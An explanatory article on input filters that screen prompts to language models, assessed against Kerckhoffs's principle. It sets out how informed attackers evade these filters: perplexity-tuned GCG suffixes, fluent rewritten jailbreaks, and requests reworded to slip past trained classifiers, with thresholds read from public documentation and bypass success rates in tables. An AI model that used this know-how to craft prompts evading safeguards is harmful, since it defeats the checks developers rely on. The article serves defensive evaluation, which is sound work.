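# Input filters for language models and attackers who know how they work

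## What an input filter does, and what Kerckhoffs's principle asks of it

An input filter is a program that checks prompts sent to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It reads each prompt before the model does, or at the same time, and blocks or reroutes any that look like attacks. Researchers also call it a detector, classifier or guardrail. Companies use filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests don't always refuse them, and because they can replace a small filter without retraining the large model.

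The relevant attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make the model act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attack defeats, which is the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

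Attackers can study a filter before they try to get past it, and much of the information about it is public. Cryptographers have long worked under the same condition. They adopted a rule, which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, that a cipher must stay safe even when the enemy has everything except the key. The equivalent test for a filter is whether it still works against someone who knows what it measures.

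### From prompt to reply

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called safety classifiers check whether a request to Claude Fable 5, a model the AI company released in June 2026, or the model's answer involves potentially harmful work. They run, for example, when a programmer asks about a crash in some networking code. For the related models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never wrote can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

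*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes what happened when a request was blocked at the model's launch. The customer's software received a refusal, usually labelled with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the customer had switched on fallback, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over the request. When the block came partway through an answer, Opus continued from the text Fable had already produced.

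*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Uber, with one check before a customer-facing assistant and another after it. Each check holds up the next step until it finishes, so the target for each is under a tenth of a second in nine calls out of ten. The input check compares a request with a written description of the assistant's purpose, so it can reject a request for medical advice sent to a ride-booking assistant as well as an attack.

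When a system has several layers of defense, an attack can get past the filter and still fail. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), counts a jailbreak as successful only if the filter lets it through and the model then produces something harmful. It distinguishes the share of attacks that pass the filter from the attack success rate, which is the share that achieve their goal despite all the defenses. A low attack success rate may therefore be due more to the model than to the filter.

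### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

Many filters give each prompt a numerical score and block the prompt if its score reaches a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

An operator cannot work out from these two rates alone what share of flagged prompts are attacks, because that also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. A million prompts would then divide as follows.

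| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All prompts | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts are attacks. The filter blocks about 105 harmless prompts for each attack it stops.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. Write π for the share of prompts that are attacks, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then

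precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

They applied it to detectors that search the records of AI agents (models that act through tools such as e-mail) for signs of a hijack. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless records, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At an attack rate of 2%, 200 times the rate in the example above, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Published tests rarely show how common false alerts would be when attacks are rare. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets.

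Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. For half of the flagged prompts in the example to be attacks, with detection still at 95%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,500, roughly a hundredth of its present rate. If a lower threshold caught the last five attacks but doubled the false positive rate to 2%, the filter would block another 9,999 harmless prompts to stop those five attacks. Real filters have performed much worse than the one in the example. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold while wrongly flagging about 3% of harmless prompts. The paper says it is doubtful that any model provider would want to deploy it at that false positive rate.

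A threshold can only separate attacks from harmless prompts if the two get different scores, and sometimes they don't. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did very well on ordinary test data, where it wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday traffic. In one run on the full set of difficult harmless prompts, 63% scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so a modest change in the threshold would not have stopped the detector from flagging the high-scoring ones. No threshold on any of the three detectors they trained kept general accuracy high while wrongly flagging 10% or less of the public security prompts.

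Some developers accept false positives on purpose. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. False positives are more bearable when blocked requests fall back to another model, since the user still gets an answer. But every filter on a general-purpose assistant must pass nearly all ordinary text, so an attacker can try to find a harmful prompt that scores like an ordinary one.

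### Kerckhoffs's requirement and Shannon's maxim

Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La Cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. This covers the material part of the system, meaning its tables, code dictionaries and machines, and expressly excludes the key. He reasoned that if many officers carry a code dictionary, every engagement puts it at risk, even if nobody is disloyal. The third requirement is that correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy.

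Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, put the principle briefly in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He considered this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and also realistic in the long run, because the enemy would eventually find out how the system works.

He also answered the objection that a real enemy often does not know which cipher is in use, by treating the choice of cipher as part of the key. An enemy who is unsure which of three equally likely types of cipher is in use has only three possibilities to consider. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. By this count, a hidden design adds some protection, but very little compared with a proper key.

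A system can reasonably rely on a secret key because a key is small, hard to guess and quick to replace. Relying on a secret design is riskier because many people must know the design, an outsider can often guess it, and a leak means building a new one. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, extends the point to any security system. Every secret is a place where the system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

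*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning. It allows a defender to hide a small amount of information on two conditions. The defender must be able to generate a new secret efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract the secret from the replies. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet these conditions, but a fixed random offset added to every output cannot, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The second condition matters even when the number of possible keys is enormous. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted ciphertext are enough to identify the key of a simple substitution cipher if the message is in English.

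An ordinary trained filter contains nothing that meets these conditions. Its behavior depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts, and replacing them means training again. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company announced it 18 days after the US government restricted the model in response to the report. That was fast for retraining, but replacing a key takes moments. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, a side effect that replacing a key doesn't have.

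In Shannon's theory, a cipher with only one possible key gives no secrecy, because an enemy who knows the system knows everything the intended reader knows. The same applies to a filter without a key. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure when the attacker knows everything except the key, so a filter without one must stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights. Some designers deliberately add a secret, such as a hidden prompt or a random choice, and their filters can at least aim to meet the principle as Kerckhoffs wrote it.

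### What an attacker can know

Attackers can learn a lot about filters from public sources. Some research papers describe them in detail. Pal and colleagues published their method, the model details and the lists of permitted and forbidden requests from their experiments, and withheld only the exact prompt that Uber uses in production. Vendor documentation names the categories that trigger a block, and the refusal can repeat the category. Developers also describe safeguards in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the public version has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Other filters can be downloaded whole. Shire and Kim ran four ready-made classifiers with their standard decision rules, and an attacker can do the same.

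Researchers have divided up this knowledge in several ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists the parts that a defender might reveal or hide, among them the architecture, the weights, the training method, the training data and any randomness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a common scale that runs from "no-box", with no knowledge and no direct access, through black-box and gray-box to white-box, where the attacker has complete access to the model and its defenses. For input filters, four levels are useful:

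1. No knowledge. The attacker is unaware of the filter and sends prompts that worked against some other system.
2. The general method. The attacker knows what kind of filter it is, for example one that measures how unusual the text is, or a classifier trained on past attacks.
3. The exact features and thresholds. The attacker knows which quantities the filter computes and where the cut-off lies, and can often estimate the verdict before sending anything.
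4. The full weights. The attacker can run the filter privately, read the exact score of any prompt and calculate which changes would lower it.

An attacker's access to a filter differs from their knowledge of it. Someone who knows nothing about a filter may still be able to send it thousands of prompts and see which ones pass. Nasr and colleagues therefore distinguish between attackers who can inspect a model's internals, those who receive its numerical scores, and those who see only its final output.

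An experiment at Uber shows that the levels of attacker knowledge need not matter equally. Pal and colleagues gave automated attackers several turns to get through and one of three amounts of information: the general architecture, the exact model and prompt structure, or the word-for-word list of permitted requests. Attackers who knew that a guardrail was present gained nothing more from knowing the exact model. The list helped most, but the guardrail still blocked over 85% of attacks from the most capable attacker, compared with more than 90% in the other conditions. These figures probably overstate how well the guardrail works, because the attackers were commercial models with safety training of their own and refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks.

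### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks against a defense. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defense to tailor the attack to it. The 95% detection rate in the earlier example is the kind of figure a static test produces, and it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against someone who keeps trying. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 14 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker can improve on those odds by learning from each failure, and can then reuse whatever worked.

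Static and adaptive tests can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Two of the defenses add marks or reminders to the model's prompt to keep it on the user's task. Static attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defense succeeded over 95% of the time.

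Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. They consider the lowest of the four levels useful only for exposing defenses that fail even there. Many filter evaluations are still at about that level. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations and found only one that tested adaptive attackers. Their own experiments also assume an attacker who does not adapt, as do those of Shire and Kim, who acknowledge the limitation.

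### Where the comparison with ciphers strains

An enemy who knows the whole design of a good cipher still faces a computation that no existing machine can finish, but learned filters offer no such barrier. Nasr and colleagues point out that a defense is not secure in this sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Kerckhoffs disagreed with officers who thought a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours. He answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who solves one message can at once read every other message under the same key. His second point is also a fairly strong objection to the argument that a filter only needs to make attacks difficult. A universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, may take a lot of work to find, but afterwards anyone who learns of it can use it until the developer closes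 the gap.

Filters also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Shannon required every encryption to have a unique inverse, so the intended reader with the key can always recover the message. A filter can't similarly guarantee that an honest user's prompt will get through. How well it works after disclosure is therefore a matter of degree, and judging it requires measuring both how many attacks get through and how many harmless prompts are blocked at the same setting. Counting only the attacks would be misleading, because a filter that blocked every prompt would stop them all even after full disclosure, but would be useless.

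The hardest difference is in defining success. Shannon could define perfect secrecy exactly, as the condition that intercepting the encrypted text leaves the enemy's probabilities for each possible message unchanged. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers often have a workable substitute, a numerical limit on how far an attacker may alter a picture. There is no agreed equivalent for harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues' formal definition relies on a second classifier to judge whether a reply is harmful, and that classifier can also err.

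Human experts also struggle to separate dangerous biology from legitimate research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By August 2026 it had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, prepared new training data from them and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Part of the drop came from a better classifier and part from a narrower definition of what to block, so attack success rates from before and after August would not be measured on the same task.

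## Filters that measure how unusual the text is

In 2023 Zou and colleagues published GCG, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. It adds a string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes) to a forbidden request, and keeps changing the string until the model complies. These strings, called adversarial suffixes, usually look like gibberish, which suggested an easy way to defend against them by blocking any prompt whose text was too unlike ordinary writing.

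These filters measure how unusual a prompt looks, regardless of what it asks for, so they rely on attacks looking stranger than harmless prompts. Once an attacker knows this, a filter's value depends on how hard it is to write an attack that looks ordinary.

### Perplexity, for a whole prompt and for a window

The usual measure is perplexity. A language model reads the prompt from left to right and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a prompt x of n tokens,

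PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ).

If every token in a text has a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. Less probable tokens raise it. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) calculated the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small public model, and considered blocking those above a threshold.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short odd string. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also tried cutting the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flagging it if any chunk scored too high. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, instead moved a window of W tokens along the prompt one token at a time and kept the highest score:

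MaxPPL(x) = max over t of exp( −(1/W) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ), where the sum runs from i = t to t + W − 1.

Suppose a prompt has 16 tokens. The model gives the first 12 a probability of 0.1 each and the last four, an odd string, a probability of 0.0001 each. The negative base-10 logarithm of the probability is 1 for each ordinary token and 4 for each odd one. The average is (12 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 16 = 1.75, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is 10^1.75, or about 56. A four-token window covering only the odd string has a perplexity of 10^4, or 10,000. If the prompt had 96 ordinary tokens instead of 12, its overall perplexity would drop to about 13, but the window's would still be 10,000.

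The size and position of the window matter. A ten-token window in the same example scores only about 158, because six ordinary tokens share it with the odd ones. Fixed chunks can also split an odd string. If two of the four odd tokens fell in one four-token chunk and two in the next, neither chunk would score above 316. A sliding window avoids this. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a finer-grained version that looks for attacks token by token.

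### Early results and false positives

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from public datasets. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200 except a group that still contained the program's placeholder text, which the researchers didn't count as attacks.

But some ordinary prompts, many of them very short, scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores also came from code, mathematics, spelling mistakes, odd symbols and languages other than English. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which also uses GPT-2, the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, and misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. The best single threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found was almost exactly 1,000, so a filter using it would block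 the sentence with the typo.

Their solution was a second classifier that used both perplexity and length. A GCG prompt is fairly long, because it consists of a complete request plus a suffix, so the classifier could learn to ignore high scores on very short prompts. They judged it by the F2 score, which combines precision P with recall R (another name for the true positive rate) and gives more weight to recall:

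F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The score rose from 87.2% with the single threshold to 94.2% with the classifier, which caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Together, these figures imply at most about two false positives among some 26,000 ordinary test prompts. However, the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which were in normal prose and had normal perplexity.

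Jain and colleagues got much worse false positive rates. On ordinary instructions from a public benchmark, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average across five models and the chunked filter flagged 8.9%. The chunked filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on which model calculated the perplexity. At the attack rate in the earlier example, one prompt in 10,000, a filter that wrongly flags 8.9% would block nearly 900 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues considered these rates untenable for a filter that rejects prompts outright, but thought they might be acceptable in a system that sends high-perplexity prompts on to other checks.

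### When the attacker aims for low perplexity

The same researchers tested what happens when the attacker knows about the filter. They had set the thresholds so that no plain harmful request from a standard list would trigger the filters, and only the suffixes could. Against GCG attacks that were not adapted to the filters, on five models, the chunked filter caught every attack, and the whole-prompt filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others.

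The researchers then made low perplexity part of the search program's goal. The adapted attacks passed the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but only 20% passed the chunked one. Their suffixes also no longer worked, as the model complied about as often as it did with the request alone. A variant of the attack did better, succeeding 52% of the time before filtering, and 32% of its prompts passed the chunked filter.

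The chunked filter kept some of its value after disclosure, mainly because programs that search for text were slow and had trouble satisfying two goals at once. Jain and colleagues claimed only that the defense held against the optimizers then available. They also argued that full white-box robustness should be only an aspiration, since companies keep their models' weights secret and a single GCG search already took hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. That argument is reasonable for commercial models but weaker for a perplexity filter, because an attacker who knows the general method can estimate the score with any public model.

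Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, had more success against the whole-prompt version. To avoid disputes about what counts as harmful, they defined an unsafe reply as one containing the word "purple" and trained three models not to produce that word. With a filter based on perplexity and length placed in front of the models, the defense stopped every GCG suffix. After they adapted the attack to the filter, the defense stopped 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of attacks on the three models.

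The adapted attack exploited the averaging in the whole-prompt formula. Almost all the adapted prompts scored lower than every natural prompt in the comparison, so no threshold could block them without also blocking ordinary text. Kim and colleagues concluded that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped the attack. That seems too strong, because the odd suffix was still in the prompt and a windowed filter, which they didn't test, might have detected it.

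*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a similar reversal for prompt injections hidden in documents. In a test with 100 malicious and 100 clean documents, the malicious ones had higher perplexity under GPT-2. A simple adaptation lowered their perplexity to 14.4, below the average for the clean documents.

A defender could also block text that is too predictable. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) suggests why this is difficult. It measured the perplexity of attack passages planted among documents that a model searches for answers. On general questions, perplexity ranked attack passages above clean ones with a score of 0.548, barely better than guessing. On a set of financial questions, the score was 0.197, far worse than guessing, because the attack passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, with an average perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. Blocking low-perplexity text instead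 would catch more of these attacks, but it would also block the most fluent genuine passages.

### Attacks in fluent prose

Mura and colleagues tested the strongest version of the filter, a sliding ten-token window, against several kinds of attack. They set the threshold so that it flagged three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%). This rate is far below those that Jain and colleagues found, but Mura and colleagues used different prompts and fitted the threshold to them. The table shows how often Qwen-7B, an open model from Alibaba, complied with 159 harmful requests.

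| Attack | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request, no attack | 43.4% | 42.8% |
| GCG, machine-optimized suffix | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN, long and mostly fluent template | 61.6% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, rewriting by another model | 56.6% | 18.9% |
| TAP, rewriting by another model | 69.8% | 20.1% |
| LatentBreak, short fluent prompt | 87.4% | 83.7% |

The window works for its original purpose. It stopped the suffixes completely, and also the AutoDAN prompts, which are fluent on average but contain short stretches of unusual text. The fluent attack lost less than four percentage points. Results on the other twelve models were broadly similar, although the fluent attack was much less effective against some of them even without the filter. The fluent attack requires access to the target model's internals, which limits who can carry it out. But it doesn't explicitly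 minimize perplexity, so an attacker who had this filter in mind might do better.

In the first row of the table, the harmful requests were not disguised, and the model complied with 43% of them. The filter stopped almost none of these because a harmful question in plain English is not unusual text.

Attackers have had good reason to write fluently since at least 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that perplexity filters have in effect made low perplexity a requirement for new attacks. An attacker can therefore choose a method that researchers have already built to pass such a filter, without finding out whether a particular company uses one. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that many of the defenses they tried for Google's Gemini models did worse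 against adaptive attacks than against static ones.

### An audit with unadapted prompts

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested whether fluent attacks need any adaptation. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord. The prompts are written in ordinary language and use framings such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The researchers ran the prompts against six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including versions of Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite. They also tested six defenses, some of which alter or erase parts of the prompt, and a separate set of multi-turn conversations. The tests produced 13,800 records.

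Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what each defense assumes and what the data should look like if that assumption is false. For perplexity filtering, they predicted almost no detections at any threshold. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, which covered 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of those records.

Nobody had adapted these prompts to the filter. Pratap and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which defense is in place, the lowest of the four levels of knowledge described earlier. Keeping the filter's details secret wouldn't have helped, because attackers were already getting past it without knowing it was there.

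The figure of 3,000 makes the result look more precise than it is. A prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, so there were at most 600 separate tests. If a prompt's score did not depend on which model received it, there were only 100. Zero detections among 100 prompts would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 3%.

It's also unclear how closely Pratap and colleagues' filter matches Alon and Kamfonas's original. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 perplexity, with a best threshold near 1,000, and then combined it with length in a trained classifier. Pratap and colleagues describe a "token-ratio detector" with a ten-token window and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. These can't sensibly be thresholds on raw perplexity, since ordinary English often scores above 10 and the filter would have flagged much of it. They are probably ratios to some baseline,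 but the paper doesn't define the ratio or name the model used to calculate it.

The paper also reports that the heuristic filtered another 803 records "without any above-threshold signal", which is hard to reconcile with zero detections. It reports that the attacks scored at or below the range of harmless prompts, but gives no perplexity figures for harmless prompts. The average attack success rate was 11.5% with the filter and 13.3% without it, but the filter can't have caused the difference because it never fired.

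These problems weaken the audit as a test of the 2023 method. They don't cast much doubt on the main finding, because Alon and Kamfonas had already reported it. Their classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

### Counting characters per token

Some jailbreaks hide a request in a code or cipher that the model can often decode but a filter trained on normal language may not recognize. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes detecting these prompts by their ratio of characters to tokens.

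The method depends on how a model's tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens. The common technique, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or fragments that often appear together, so frequent words end up as single tokens. Encoded text contains few familiar sequences, so it breaks into many short tokens. In one example from the paper, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 after a simple letter-shifting cipher (2.1 characters per token). The filter flags text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for this tokenizer.

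Because every prompt has to be split into tokens anyway, the check costs almost nothing. Calculating perplexity requires running a language model.

Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: binary, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as text), a letter-shifting cipher, reversed text, and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The best thresholds for four tokenizers were between 2.69 and 2.92. Accuracy was 99.1% to 99.8% for the individual encodings and 99.7% to 99.9% for all five together. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals.

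Accuracy is not very informative here because encoded prompts outnumbered ordinary ones by five to one. A filter that flagged everything would have been right about 83% of the time, and one with 99.8% accuracy could still wrongly flag up to about 1.2% of ordinary prompts. The paper also doesn't mention a separate test set, so the thresholds may have been scored on the prompts used to choose them.

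The method works much worse on Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest adding GPT-2's tokenizer to recognize these scripts first. They do not cover encoded text in such languages. For prompts that mix plain and encoded text, they propose a sliding window of about five tokens, but they give only an example and no error rates.

The paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could easily predict the filter's decisions, because the paper gives the thresholds and several of the tokenizers come with models that anyone can download. Checking whether a prompt will pass then takes only a division. Fluent jailbreaks of the kind Pratap and colleagues collected should pass unchanged, since they consist of ordinary words.

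There is still a reasonable case for using the filter as one part of a system. If it reliably blocked encoded text, an informed attacker would have to write the request in normal language, which a filter based on meaning is more likely to recognize. This benefit could remain even when attackers know how the filter works. But it requires that no usable encoding has tokens of normal length, and the experiments don't establish that. The paper tested only the five standard encodings, and it mentions that attackers have designed more complex ciphers of their own.

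### Thresholds in vendor documentation

Commercial documentation can give an attacker everything needed to calculate whether a filter will flag a prompt. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a page in the manual for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes two checks based on perplexity. It says that the public model gpt2-large calculates the scores, and it gives the default thresholds to two decimal places.

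The first check divides the length of a prompt by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. A prompt of length 2,000 with a perplexity of 20 would score 100 and be flagged. The check therefore flags long, fluent text, the opposite of a GCG suffix, and may catch some role-play jailbreaks. At the default threshold, it detected only 31% of jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and wrongly flagged 7.4% of other prompts.

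The second check calculates perplexity separately for the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags values above 1,845.65. It caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks with a false positive rate of 0.04%. However, NVIDIA had set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so catching 49 of them was guaranteed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the check would catch new attacks, even ones not designed to evade it. Both checks are intended only for English, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false positives on other text, including code.

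Customers need the error rates to decide whether the checks suit their product, and they need to know that requests go through unchecked if the detector is unavailable. The exact default thresholds are also useful to customers, but an attacker who knows the thresholds can run the same public model and see the verdict in advance.

A customer can choose different thresholds and keep them private. This adds some uncertainty for the attacker, but a threshold makes a poor key in Kerckhoffs's sense because it is a single number, the published default is a good first guess, and changing it also changes how many attacks and harmless prompts the filter blocks. No workable threshold would stop a fluent jailbreak that scores like an ordinary prompt.

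## Classifiers trained on examples of attacks

Filters that look for unusual text miss fluent jailbreaks. Many developers instead train a classifier on prompts that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless. Such a classifier can use a prompt's subject and phrasing, so it catches many attacks with normal perplexity. But it learns what an attack is from its training examples, so an informed attacker can try to write an attack that doesn't resemble them.

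### Two common designs

In the simpler design, an existing embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The developer trains only a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is an attack. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers.

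Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected 467,057 different prompts, 24% of them malicious, and trained classifiers on 80% of the full set. Their best filter was a random forest that read 1,536-number embeddings from an OpenAI model. They report that it had a precision of 0.867, a recall of 0.870 and an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.764. AUC is a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

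These three figures can't all describe how well the filter detects malicious prompts. With 24% of prompts malicious, that precision and recall would imply an AUC of at least 0.83. The figures are consistent if the precision and recall are averages over malicious and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each, and the AUC comes from yes-or-no verdicts. In that case, the filter caught only about 56% of malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. The paper also reports that this filter beat four fine-tuned detectors, but their figures are inconsistent in a similar way.

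In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) describe a similar filter built at NVIDIA. They trained several classifiers on about 17,000 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks. The best was a random forest using an embedding model from the data company Snowflake. The table shows its results on three test sets. The F1 score combines precision and recall with equal weight.

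| Test set | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.96 |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 0.28 |

Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three because its prompts come from places where people share jailbreaks, such as Reddit and Discord. However, JailbreakHub and most of the training data come from the same earlier study, so the filter may have done well partly because the prompts resembled its training data. On ToxicChat, a separate collection, the filter missed four out of five jailbreaks.

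In the other common design, developers take a small language model and continue training it on labelled prompts. This is called fine-tuning, and it can adjust all of the model's weights, including those that determine how it represents text. Two detectors from the security company Protect AI have 184 million weights each, and Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million, far fewer than the models they protect.

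Neither design is clearly better. When Galinkin and Sablotny ran Prompt Guard on the same test sets, it missed only 19% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat and wrongly flagged 2% of the other prompts. On JailbreakHub it missed about as many jailbreaks as the random forest, but wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless prompts.

### Learning what past attacks looked like

A simplified example with two measurements shows why these classifiers can fail. Suppose x measures how closely a prompt's wording resembles known jailbreaks and y measures how close its subject is to forbidden ones, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The attacks in the training data average x = 8 and y = 6. The harmless prompts average x = 2 and y = 4, since many harmless questions touch on sensitive subjects. A simple classifier assigns each new prompt to the nearer of the two averages. This is equivalent to flagging it when

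3x + y > 20.

The classifier gives wording three times as much weight as subject because the two groups of training examples differed by six points in wording and two in subject.

| Prompt | x | y | 3x + y | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical past attack | 8 | 6 | 30 | Flagged |
| The same request in plainer wording | 4 | 6 | 18 | Passes |
| Harmless question that quotes a jailbreak | 7 | 2 | 23 | Flagged |

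The second prompt asks for the same thing as the first, but passes because its wording is closer to that of the harmless examples.

The developer could retrain on the new attack. If reworded requests made up half of the attack examples, the average attack would move to x = 6 and y = 6, and the rule would become 2x + y > 13. The reworded request would now score 14 and be flagged. But a version with x = 3 would score 12 and pass. A harmless prompt with x = 5 and y = 4, which passed under the old rule, would now be a false positive.

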